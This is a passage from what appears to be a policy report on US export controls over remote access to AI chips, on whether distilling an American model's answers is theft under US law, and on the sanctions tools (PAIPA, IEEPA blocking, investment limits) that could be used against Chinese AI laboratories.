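The Biden administration used a higher figure in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced and that the new rule formally rescinds. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the Diffusion Rule treated shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient as too small to pose a significant security risk. That is about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose, because the older figure limited purchases and the new one limits what Chinese customers can use remotely.

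BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across them. If one site provides 500 H100s to a Chinese customer and a linked site provides 300, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither site would exceed it alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also expects the threshold and the way BIS calculates the total to be important subjects for public comment.

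### Licences for five more countries

BIS also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said pose a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the shipments are reported monthly.

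The two requirements can apply together or separately. In the examples below, each data centre is unconnected to any other and would provide all its H100s to the named customer.

| Shipment | Licence under § 744.24? | Licence for the destination? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator, for a Beijing laboratory | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator, for a Malaysian bank | No | Yes |
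| 2,000 H100s to an American company's Malaysian data centre, for a Malaysian bank | No | No, subject to reporting |
| 2,000 H100s to an American company's Malaysian data centre, for a Beijing laboratory | Yes | No, subject to reporting |
| 2,000 H100s to a French operator in France, for a Beijing laboratory | Yes | No |
| 500 H100s to a French operator in France, for a Beijing laboratory | No | No |

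The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in South-East Asia because they can expand there without waiting for a destination licence that local competitors need. BIS presumably trusts American companies more, or at least can penalise them more easily.

BIS also threatened consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the rule's release, as EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported.

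### Who is the customer?

To comply with § 744.24, a data centre operator has to know where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which can be hard to establish. A data centre in Johor may have a contract with a Singaporean company owned by a holding company in a jurisdiction that keeps share registers private. The Singaporean company may also resell computing time. Because BIS covers indirect access, the operator also has to ask about its customers' customers, and its customers have little commercial reason to answer.

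The headquarters test also differs from the suspended Affiliates Rule, which adds up the shares held by listed companies. A cloud company run from Singapore might have several Chinese minority investors and still have no Chinese parent. Its suppliers must look into those investors, but they may still have to use their judgement about whether the company meets the test. Every seller in the chain may have to decide this separately, often from the same incomplete documents.

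Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, had expected heavier compliance requirements for South-East Asian cloud providers and data centre operators in August. Chip companies had already complained about the AI Diffusion Rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called it "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data", and objected that the government was imposing licences and country quotas on mainstream products regardless of how customers used them or how large their clusters were.

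The new rule addresses some of this criticism. It has no quotas, and § 744.24 applies only to certain customers above a certain size. The licences for the five countries are closer to what SIA disliked, since a Malaysian hospital's supplier may need one too. The industry also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies. BIS had been issuing opinions on cloud computing for 17 years, so remote access was not a sudden problem, but giving notice might have encouraged a rush of shipments.

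### Megaspeed and Apex

Within days of the rule, BIS listed a group of companies that shows how hard it can be to trace ownership. Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought large quantities of Nvidia chips. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, now owns it. Anyone who traced its ownership only as far as Swiftdata would conclude that Megaspeed was Singaporean, but Johnson calls it a Chinese company.

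According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and Commerce agents inspected a site with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

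BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026. It named seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Swiftdata, and required a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were helping, or would help, to divert advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. It did not allege that any diversion had taken place or identify any chips or recipients, but the Entity List's standard allows it to act on a risk. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

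One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that this may be the first time Washington has put an Alibaba unit on the list. Corporate records show that Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian unit as collateral, and began importing Nvidia chips within a week.

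A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Alibaba rent computing power and that the payment was a deposit. Young cloud companies often wait for a committed customer before they buy chips. Alibaba's money may therefore have helped Megaspeed to expand, but the payment is consistent with either a lawful rental or a diversion. In 2024 such a rental generally did not need a licence. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). BIS has not published the findings that led it to list Apex.

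The investigation depends partly on Singapore's cooperation, since American agents have no police powers there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said inquiries into Megaspeed were continuing and he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American export controls.

### Penalties and prosecutions

BIS can punish a violation of the EAR without going to court. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $374,000 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. An unlicensed sale of $100 million in servers could therefore cost the seller $200 million.

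BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR. Others may not supply such items to the denied party or export them on its behalf. A denial order resembles an Entity List designation, but it can also stop an American company from exporting its own products. When BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can impose a temporary order of up to 180 days and renew it.

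Wilful violations are crimes under the Export Control Reform Act. The Justice Department can seek up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each one, and can bring separate smuggling charges.

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in civil and criminal penalties. It had sold design tools to a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List for its work on supercomputers. Because Cadence had a large American business to protect, the government had far more leverage over it than it has over a small trading company in Asia.

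In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a Texas case to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Prosecutors said Hsu and the company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 AI chips. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China.

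Neither case involved renting computing power, and § 744.24 is too recent to have produced a prosecution. A foreign data centre that breaks the rule may have no staff or assets in the United States, but BIS could still fine its American suppliers if they knew about its customers, or cut the data centre off from new chips. BIS used suppliers' licences in a similar way when it allowed H200 sales to China in January 2026. The terms published in the Federal Register require Chinese recipients to screen their customers for unauthorised remote users. Checking compliance would require cooperation inside China.

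## Is copying a model's answers theft under US law?

No American court has decided whether unauthorised distillation is theft. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, told the New York Times that it was "not clear" whether the practice was illegal (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*). The question also affects sanctions, because the State Department can sanction foreign companies for stealing American trade secrets. It did so in October 2026 over AI technology taken from Google. It could use the same law against DeepSeek or Moonshot only if a model's answers, or what a rival learns from them, count as trade secrets.

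### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. The company must prove that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the information was valuable because competitors didn't know it and couldn't readily discover it by proper means. It must also prove that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly.

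A model's parameters would probably qualify as a trade secret, since companies like Anthropic guard them closely. But distilling Claude yields only its answers, which Anthropic sends to any paying customer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concludes that outputs are not trade secrets. It adds that a company would struggle to prove how much of the new model's ability came from the copied answers. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers a trade-secret claim "very unlikely" to succeed on the facts the laboratories describe.

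The law also expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the comparison with distillation, in which a competitor pays for access, queries the model to see how it behaves, and builds its own. The article also gives the opposing theory that the secret is everything the model has learned at a cost of billions of dollars, and that distillation extracts it even though the owner never released it. This theory has some appeal, although distillation does not reveal the model's parameters, which are the most obvious secret.

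The alleged false accounts help the American companies here, because the statute lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret. The companies could also cite a 2020 appeals court decision about Compulife, which offered free life insurance quotes on a public website. The court held that a competitor's automated collection of more than 43 million quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone was free to look up a few. But Compulife's quotes came from an existing secret database, and enough of them reproduced a large part of it, whereas sixteen million answers from Claude do not reproduce the model.

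In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a Canadian rival, Pathway Medical. It accused Pathway of misappropriating trade secrets and breaching a contract by extracting data from OpenEvidence's system. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) presented the suit as a test of whether such extraction is lawful reverse engineering.

### Economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime, with up to ten years in prison per count. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. The maximum is 15 years and a $5 million fine for economic espionage, where they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one.

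Both offences require a trade secret, so prosecutors would face the same difficulty with distilled answers as a private company, and they would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. The Chinese military's purchases of systems built on DeepSeek's models might suggest that the government benefited, but they would not show what DeepSeek's engineers intended when they queried an American model.

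### Computer fraud

Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) may suit the alleged facts better because it doesn't require the information taken to be secret. The Act generally requires proof that someone intentionally used a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access they had, and obtained information. The Center for Data Innovation thinks that campaigns involving thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violated it. LawAI says more cautiously that false identities could support a civil or criminal claim, but that an ordinary breach of a website's terms generally does not.

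The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in an official database. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had permission to use the database and his improper purpose was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a customer with a genuine account who uses Claude's answers to train a rival has probably broken a contract but not committed computer fraud.

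A company that returns under a false name after Anthropic has banned it is in a weaker position. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, which had kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. According to Just Security, new accounts appeared within hours of Anthropic banning old ones. Prosecutors could argue this shows that the people responsible knew they had no permission, but they would still have to prove who those people were and whom they worked for.

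Even a successful CFAA suit would punish the access and not the training. The company suing generally needs losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating 24,000 accounts would easily exceed that. But in *Van Buren* the court associated "loss" with technological harm, such as damaged files, so the company might recover very little for the abilities a competitor had gained.

### Copyright and contract

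To win a copyright case, Anthropic would have to own a copyright in Claude's answers and show that the defendant had copied protected expression. The Congressional Research Service reports that American courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author. Before generative AI, they had rejected claims involving a monkey's photographs, a living garden and a book supposedly inspired by celestial beings. In a distillation campaign, any human contribution to the answers would have come from the person who wrote the prompts, who would have been working for the accused laboratory.

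CSIS's *Protecting Our Edge* adds that distillation reproduces what a model does without directly copying its code. A defendant could also plead fair use, which allows some copying for a new purpose. *License to Distill*, from the investment firm Variant, argues that Anthropic's best reply would be a case in which a court rejected this defence. In that case, the start-up ROSS Intelligence had copied summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing research tool. But people wrote those summaries, unlike a model's answers. American AI companies also rely on fair use to defend their own training on other people's work, so they have reason to be wary of arguing for a narrow version of it.

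Breach of contract is the simplest theory. Anthropic would need to show that the laboratory, or someone acting for it, accepted the terms of service, broke them and caused a loss. Anthropic's terms forbid the conduct it alleges, and giving a false name doesn't normally free a customer from an agreement. But the loss would be hard to calculate, and the agreement wouldn't bind other developers who later downloaded the resulting model. Breach of contract is also not a crime, and LawAI objects that counting every breach of terms as theft would leave the concept with "no limiting principle".

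### Defendants in China

All these theories are weaker against a defendant in China. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and a civil judgment is worth little if the defendant has no assets an American court can reach. Much of the evidence about how a model was trained would also be in China, where a 2021 law forbids companies from giving locally stored data to foreign courts without official approval.

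In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the department asked the court to dismiss the charges with prejudice, which would bar it from bringing them again. American courts have more power over Chinese companies that do business in the United States. Motorola, for example, won a judgment of several hundred million dollars against Hytera, a Chinese manufacturer that sold radios there, over stolen source code.

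### The case of Linwei Ding

The government's most prominent AI trade-secret case concerned a defendant in California and plainly confidential files. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he uploaded 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents covered the AI chips Google designs, the networking between them, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one computer.

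While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan in Beijing at the "Demo Day" of MiraclePlus, which The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes as a prestigious investment firm. Prosecutors said he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

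In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to overturn the verdict. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported in June that Chhabria had upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August, Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions.

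The judge's decision depended on timing. Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, though the judge had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated it. They told the jury that he stole the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his interest in working with Chinese state bodies dated from autumn 2023. They argued that Ding had planned to work with the state all along, and pointed out that he had downloaded the same files to his laptop in December 2023. The judge was not persuaded, partly because they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding that, by late 2023, Ding had merely formed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government".

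On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

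### How PAIPA works

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) lets the government punish foreign companies without suing or prosecuting them. It became law on 5 January 2023 and applies only to thefts on or after that date. The president must report regularly to Congress on foreign persons who:

- knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets;
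- gave significant financial, material or technological support to such a theft, or goods or services that supported it;
- belong to, are under the control of, or act for a person who did any of these things; or
- are chief executives or board members of a company that did them.

The theft must also have contributed materially to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to result in one. PAIPA does not require a link to a foreign government, so the dismissal of Ding's espionage charges did not protect the companies connected to him.

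The act uses the Economic Espionage Act's definition of a trade secret but sets no minimum value for a "significant" theft. The phrase "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" also leaves open how much a company that only benefited must have known. *US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent*, published by the law firm Morgan Lewis before anyone had used PAIPA, noted that it was unclear what level of proof was needed and whether a court had to find a theft first.

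Once the president has identified a company, he must impose at least five of 12 possible sanctions. These include freezing its property, adding it to the Entity List and excluding it from government contracts. For an individual, the penalties are frozen property and a ban on entering the United States. The president can waive sanctions if he determines that this is in the national interest and notifies Congress within 15 days. A president who didn't want to upset trade talks could therefore use the waiver or decline to identify the company in the first place.

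The administration first used PAIPA on 24 February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). It sanctioned the Russian businessman Sergey Zelenyuk; his company Operation Zero, which trades in hacking tools; and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The case involved eight secret hacking tools that an employee had stolen from an American defence contractor. The Treasury simultaneously sanctioned Zelenyuk and Operation Zero under an older cyber-sanctions order, so the government did not have to rely on PAIPA alone.

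### The designations of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the State Department used PAIPA against Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. Two of the three are venture capital funds that MiraclePlus manages. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the third as a business wholly owned by the older fund. OFAC's entries for all three list PAIPA as the only legal basis.

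The department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets since 5 January 2023. This finding was fairly straightforward, because Ding had founded the company and a jury had convicted him of the theft. He uploaded some of the files in 2022, before PAIPA existed, but continued until spring 2023. The judge reportedly called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but a clumsy theft can still be significant if the files are valuable.

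MiraclePlus's link to the crime was less direct, and Ding was the only defendant in the criminal case. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports the State Department's account of that link. Ding applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme and cited his experience with Google's internal systems. He promoted Zhisuan's ability to replicate Google's AI infrastructure for use in China. MiraclePlus then gave Zhisuan seed funding in return for a stake.

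This shows that MiraclePlus supported a company built around Google's technology, but it is weaker evidence that MiraclePlus knew about the stolen files. Founders often advertise their experience at large technology companies and may lawfully use the general skills they learned there. The promise to replicate Google's infrastructure was more suspicious, and an investor could have asked how Ding planned to do it. The department has not made public any evidence of what MiraclePlus asked or what Ding answered. The investment also seems to have come after the uploads ended, so MiraclePlus could have benefited from the theft but probably did not finance it.

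OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the same five measures for both funds and the related business:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Blocking of property | Freezes all property under US jurisdiction and bars transactions, except imports of goods |
| Limit on loans | Bars US financial institutions from lending more than $10 million in any 12 months, with an exception in the act |
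| Foreign exchange ban | Bars currency transactions under US jurisdiction |
| Banking ban | Bars transfers and payments under US jurisdiction that involve the entity |
| Investment ban | Bars Americans from buying significant amounts of its shares or debt |

PAIPA requires at least five measures, and the ones imposed here overlap heavily. The ban on dealing with the funds, for example, already stops Americans from lending them $10 million, which a separate measure also prohibits. The exception for imported goods has little effect on a venture capital fund. But the investment ban reaches well beyond Zhisuan, because Americans can no longer put money into either fund, even to support start-ups unconnected to Ding.

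OFAC issued two general licences, which permit certain transactions without individual applications. General Licence 1 permits transactions already authorised under the government's cyber-sanctions regulations, such as some legal services and emergency medical care. General Licence 2 lets people wind down existing dealings with some of the blocked entities but does not cover new business. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that this second licence lasts until 19 January 2027.

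### From copied files to copied answers

In both the February and October cases, an employee took confidential material from an American company, and a criminal conviction established the theft. The distillation cases involve neither an employee taking confidential material nor a criminal conviction.

| | Ding's files | Answers allegedly distilled from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who was allowed to see them | Google employees with a duty of confidentiality | Any customer with permitted access |
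| How the accused obtained them | An employee copied them | Claude produced them in reply to prompts |
| What they contained | Internal details of hardware and software | Answers, but no parameters or internal documents |
| Alleged deception | Ding hid the copying from his employer | Users gave false account details |
| Court finding | Guilty on seven counts of theft | None |

The designations therefore do little to support the claim that distillation is theft. Even Just Security advises against starting with PAIPA because its legal footing for model outputs is "less settled".

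The State Department could still try to impose sanctions under PAIPA, which leaves the initial finding to the executive branch. American judges often defer to the executive on foreign policy and national security. A sanctioned laboratory would have to challenge the decision in an American court, where Chinese companies sometimes win. In 2021, the phone maker Xiaomi obtained an injunction against a Pentagon decision to label it a Chinese military company. The laboratory would have a good argument that the government had misread the definition of a trade secret.

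Congress could remove the doubt. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes adding a clause to the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act that would treat foreign companies the government identifies under the bill as having taken part in significant trade-secret theft. This would help make PAIPA sanctions available. The version that cleared committee 43 to 0 in April had no such clause.

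The October case matters more as a warning to investors, because it shows that the State Department will sanction an investment firm, and funds that back many other companies, over seed money for one start-up. If the government ever treated distillation as trade-secret theft, it could also sanction the investors behind Chinese AI laboratories. Under current law, PAIPA would fit much better if an insider had given a laboratory an American model's parameters or internal documents, but the public accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not include that.

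## What would full financial sanctions do?

Full blocking sanctions would freeze any property a Chinese AI laboratory has in the United States and bar Americans from almost all business with it. The ban would cover the payments, purchases and investments that an Entity List designation still allows. Unlike sanctions under PAIPA, blocking sanctions don't require the theft of a trade secret, so the Treasury would not have to settle whether a model's answers count as trade secrets.

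### How blocking works

Most US sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. A new programme against unauthorised distillation would take four steps:

1. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.
2. He signs an executive order describing the conduct he wants to punish.
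3. OFAC designates people and companies that fit the description and publishes their names on its list of Specially Designated Nationals.
4. Americans who hold a designated party's property freeze it and report it to OFAC, and all Americans stop dealing with that party.

Having to declare an emergency does little to constrain a president. Presidents have declared dozens, and judges rarely question them. The first under IEEPA, over Iran in 1979, is still in force because every president since has renewed it. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling left the power to freeze property intact.

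OFAC normally gives no warning before sanctioning a company, since the company could use the time to move its money. It also publishes little of its evidence. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, published by Just Security, notes that the records behind designations often include classified intelligence, so they hold up well in court but the public learns little from them.

A frozen bank balance still belongs to the designated company, but nobody can move it without a licence from OFAC. The ban on dealings applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, so an American engineer at a blocked laboratory in Beijing would have to resign. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to about $378,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, even if it didn't know the other party was blocked. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

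The Treasury's 50 Percent Rule also blocks any company that is at least half owned by blocked parties. This rule is in force, unlike the similar Affiliates Rule, so a laboratory could not escape the sanctions by moving its business to a new subsidiary.

Foreigners outside the United States can generally keep dealing with a blocked company as long as no American person, bank or product is involved. Secondary sanctions are meant to discourage such dealings. An executive order usually lets OFAC designate anyone who gives a blocked party material support, and under some programmes foreign banks can also lose their accounts at American banks. A Malaysian data centre with a blocked customer would have to decide whether the customer was worth the risk of losing access to dollars.

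### Does the cyber-sanctions order already cover distillation?

The Treasury may not need a new executive order to sanction Chinese AI developers. President Obama signed Executive Order 13694 in 2015 to punish malicious cyber activity from abroad, and the Treasury used it in February 2026 against the Russian dealer in stolen hacking tools. The order covers the use of computers to misappropriate economic resources for commercial advantage, if this threatens US national security or the economy. Just Security says the order "might reach" distillation.

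There is a good case that the order covers the alleged campaigns. They ran over the internet, relied on false accounts, and helped the companies build competing products. President Biden also widened the order in January 2025 to cover intellectual property and confidential business information, so the government would not have to prove that anyone took a trade secret. The case is weakest on the word "misappropriate", because the answers went to accounts that Anthropic had, at least for a time, allowed to use Claude. A court would probably defer to the Treasury on this, but none has ruled on it.

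Just Security still prefers a new order. It argues that one written to address distillation would send a clearer message, and that the cyber order allows only full blocking. A new order could include milder steps, such as barring American cloud companies from renting computing power to a laboratory for training models.

### What would happen to a blocked laboratory?

Suppose OFAC blocked Northlake, an imaginary AI lab in Beijing. Northlake rents servers from an American cloud company, sells access to its model for dollars, and is partly owned by a California venture fund. It also offers a phone app and publishes its model's weights.

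The cloud company would have to cut Northlake off at once unless OFAC allowed time to wind down the contract. It could not refund money Northlake had paid in advance, because that money would be frozen. Unlike the November rule on remote access, blocking would cover even a single server in Virginia.

Northlake would also lose most of its dollar income. Dollar transfers between foreign banks usually pass through banks in New York, which would freeze them, and American card networks would stop processing its subscription payments. Chinese customers could still pay in yuan through Chinese banks. Blocking would therefore do much less damage to a laboratory that earns its money at home than to one that depends on foreign customers.

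The venture fund would keep its shares but could not sell them, collect dividends or invest more without a licence. OFAC sometimes gives investors a few months to sell to non-Americans, though they may get a poor price when every American shareholder has to sell at once.

Apple and Google would probably remove Northlake's app, because running a developer's account and collecting its subscription fees are services to that developer. Apple removed the app of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in 2022 after the United States imposed blocking sanctions on the bank. However, Northlake or its users could challenge the removal of a chatbot, because IEEPA has an exemption for information.

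### The exemption for informational materials

The president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks, compact discs and news feeds. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. A separate exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

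The exemptions became important in August 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese video app TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. The Commerce Department then ordered American companies to stop distributing the apps and providing certain technical services to them.

Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the removal of TikTok from app stores that September, hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not what users posted. Nichols found that TikTok would probably win because users shared videos, pictures and news on the app, and the order would at least indirectly stop them. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by TikTok creators. Nichols suspended the remaining restrictions in December.

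Judge Laurel Beeler in California suspended the WeChat ban for a different reason. She found that it raised serious questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before an appeals court had ruled on the exemption.

A chatbot is a harder case than TikTok. Its answers are information, but Treasury sanctions regulations generally limit the exemption to material that already exists when the transaction takes place. Unlike a TikTok video, a chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it, so the Treasury could treat the chatbot as a service that a blocked company performs for Americans. Users could argue that they are receiving text "regardless of format" and that the regulation cannot narrow a right Congress gave them.

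### Could Americans keep running the model?

American companies already run Chinese open-weight models on a large scale. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. If OFAC blocked Northlake, such companies could no longer buy support from it or pay for access to its hosted model. It is unclear whether they could keep running copies they had already downloaded.

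The exemption offers them one defence. Published weights are a finished file that anyone can copy, and American appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. The other side can argue that a model, unlike a book or film, is mainly a tool that companies install to do work, and that Congress may not have meant to exempt software that can replace a company department. Congress last changed the exemption in 1994, and no court has applied it to model weights.

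The companies could also argue that their copies are not Northlake's property. IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In 2022 the Treasury blocked Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not block some of the service's programs, because nobody could change them or stop others from using them, so nobody owned them. Northlake similarly has no control over a copy on an American company's server. But it may hold a copyright in the weights and could have attached conditions to their use, which might count as an interest.

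The licence could therefore matter a lot. Some open-weight licences require little more than a copyright notice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American company could not negotiate such an agreement with a blocked laboratory or pay for it.

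The Treasury said in its guidance on Tornado Cash that Americans could copy, publish, discuss and teach the open-source code, as long as they didn't engage in a prohibited transaction. Similar guidance for Northlake would probably protect a university that studied the weights. A website that hosted the weights would be safer if someone other than Northlake had uploaded them, because hosting Northlake's own account would be a service to Northlake.

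Many companies may not know that they are using a blocked laboratory's work, but the law can still penalise them for unknowing violations. The two House committees warn that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that replacing such copies can take months. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls for wind-down periods and general licences to limit the disruption. A general licence for weights that were already public would remove most of the legal risk, but it would leave Americans free to use whatever the laboratory had gained through distillation.

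Blocking sanctions would come closer than the Entity List to cutting off American access to open models, though they too might not stop people from downloading weights. Axios reported in July that the administration had earlier considered using the Entity List against the risks of open models, and said this would effectively cut off American access, which overstates what the list does.

### Milder lists and investment limits

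The government can also restrict particular kinds of business without freezing a company's assets.

| Measure | What it bars | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon purchases from the company and, later, purchases of products containing its goods | Private trade and investment |
| NS-CMIC List | American trading in the company's public shares and bonds | Private investment, sales and purchases |
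| Outbound-investment rules | Certain American investments in Chinese AI developers | Most trading in public shares, and all ordinary trade |
| Blocking sanctions | Nearly all dealings | Exempt or licensed transactions |

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The definition includes companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using commercial technology for military purposes. The Pentagon expanded the list in June 2026, the same month that a ban on its buying directly from listed companies took effect. A ban on indirect purchases follows in June 2027. In December 2025, some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to the list.

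The purchasing ban would have almost no effect on a Chinese laboratory, because the Pentagon is not a likely customer. But Just Security expects the official US label of "military company" to make it harder for a laboratory to attract foreign investors and university partners, even where the law allows them to work with it.

The Treasury maintains the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC List), which covers companies in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. Americans may not buy the publicly traded shares or bonds of companies on the list. The Treasury added SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, in December 2021, as the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong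 Kong in January 2026, would be exposed to the same ban if the Treasury added them, but it would not affect a laboratory with no publicly traded shares or bonds.

Limits on outbound investment fill some of that gap because they cover stakes in private companies. Under Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025, Americans must report investments in a Chinese developer whose model took more than 10²³ operations to train, and may not invest if it took more than 10²⁵. A lower threshold applies to models trained mainly on biological data, and the rules ban investment in systems for military use regardless of how much computing they took to train.

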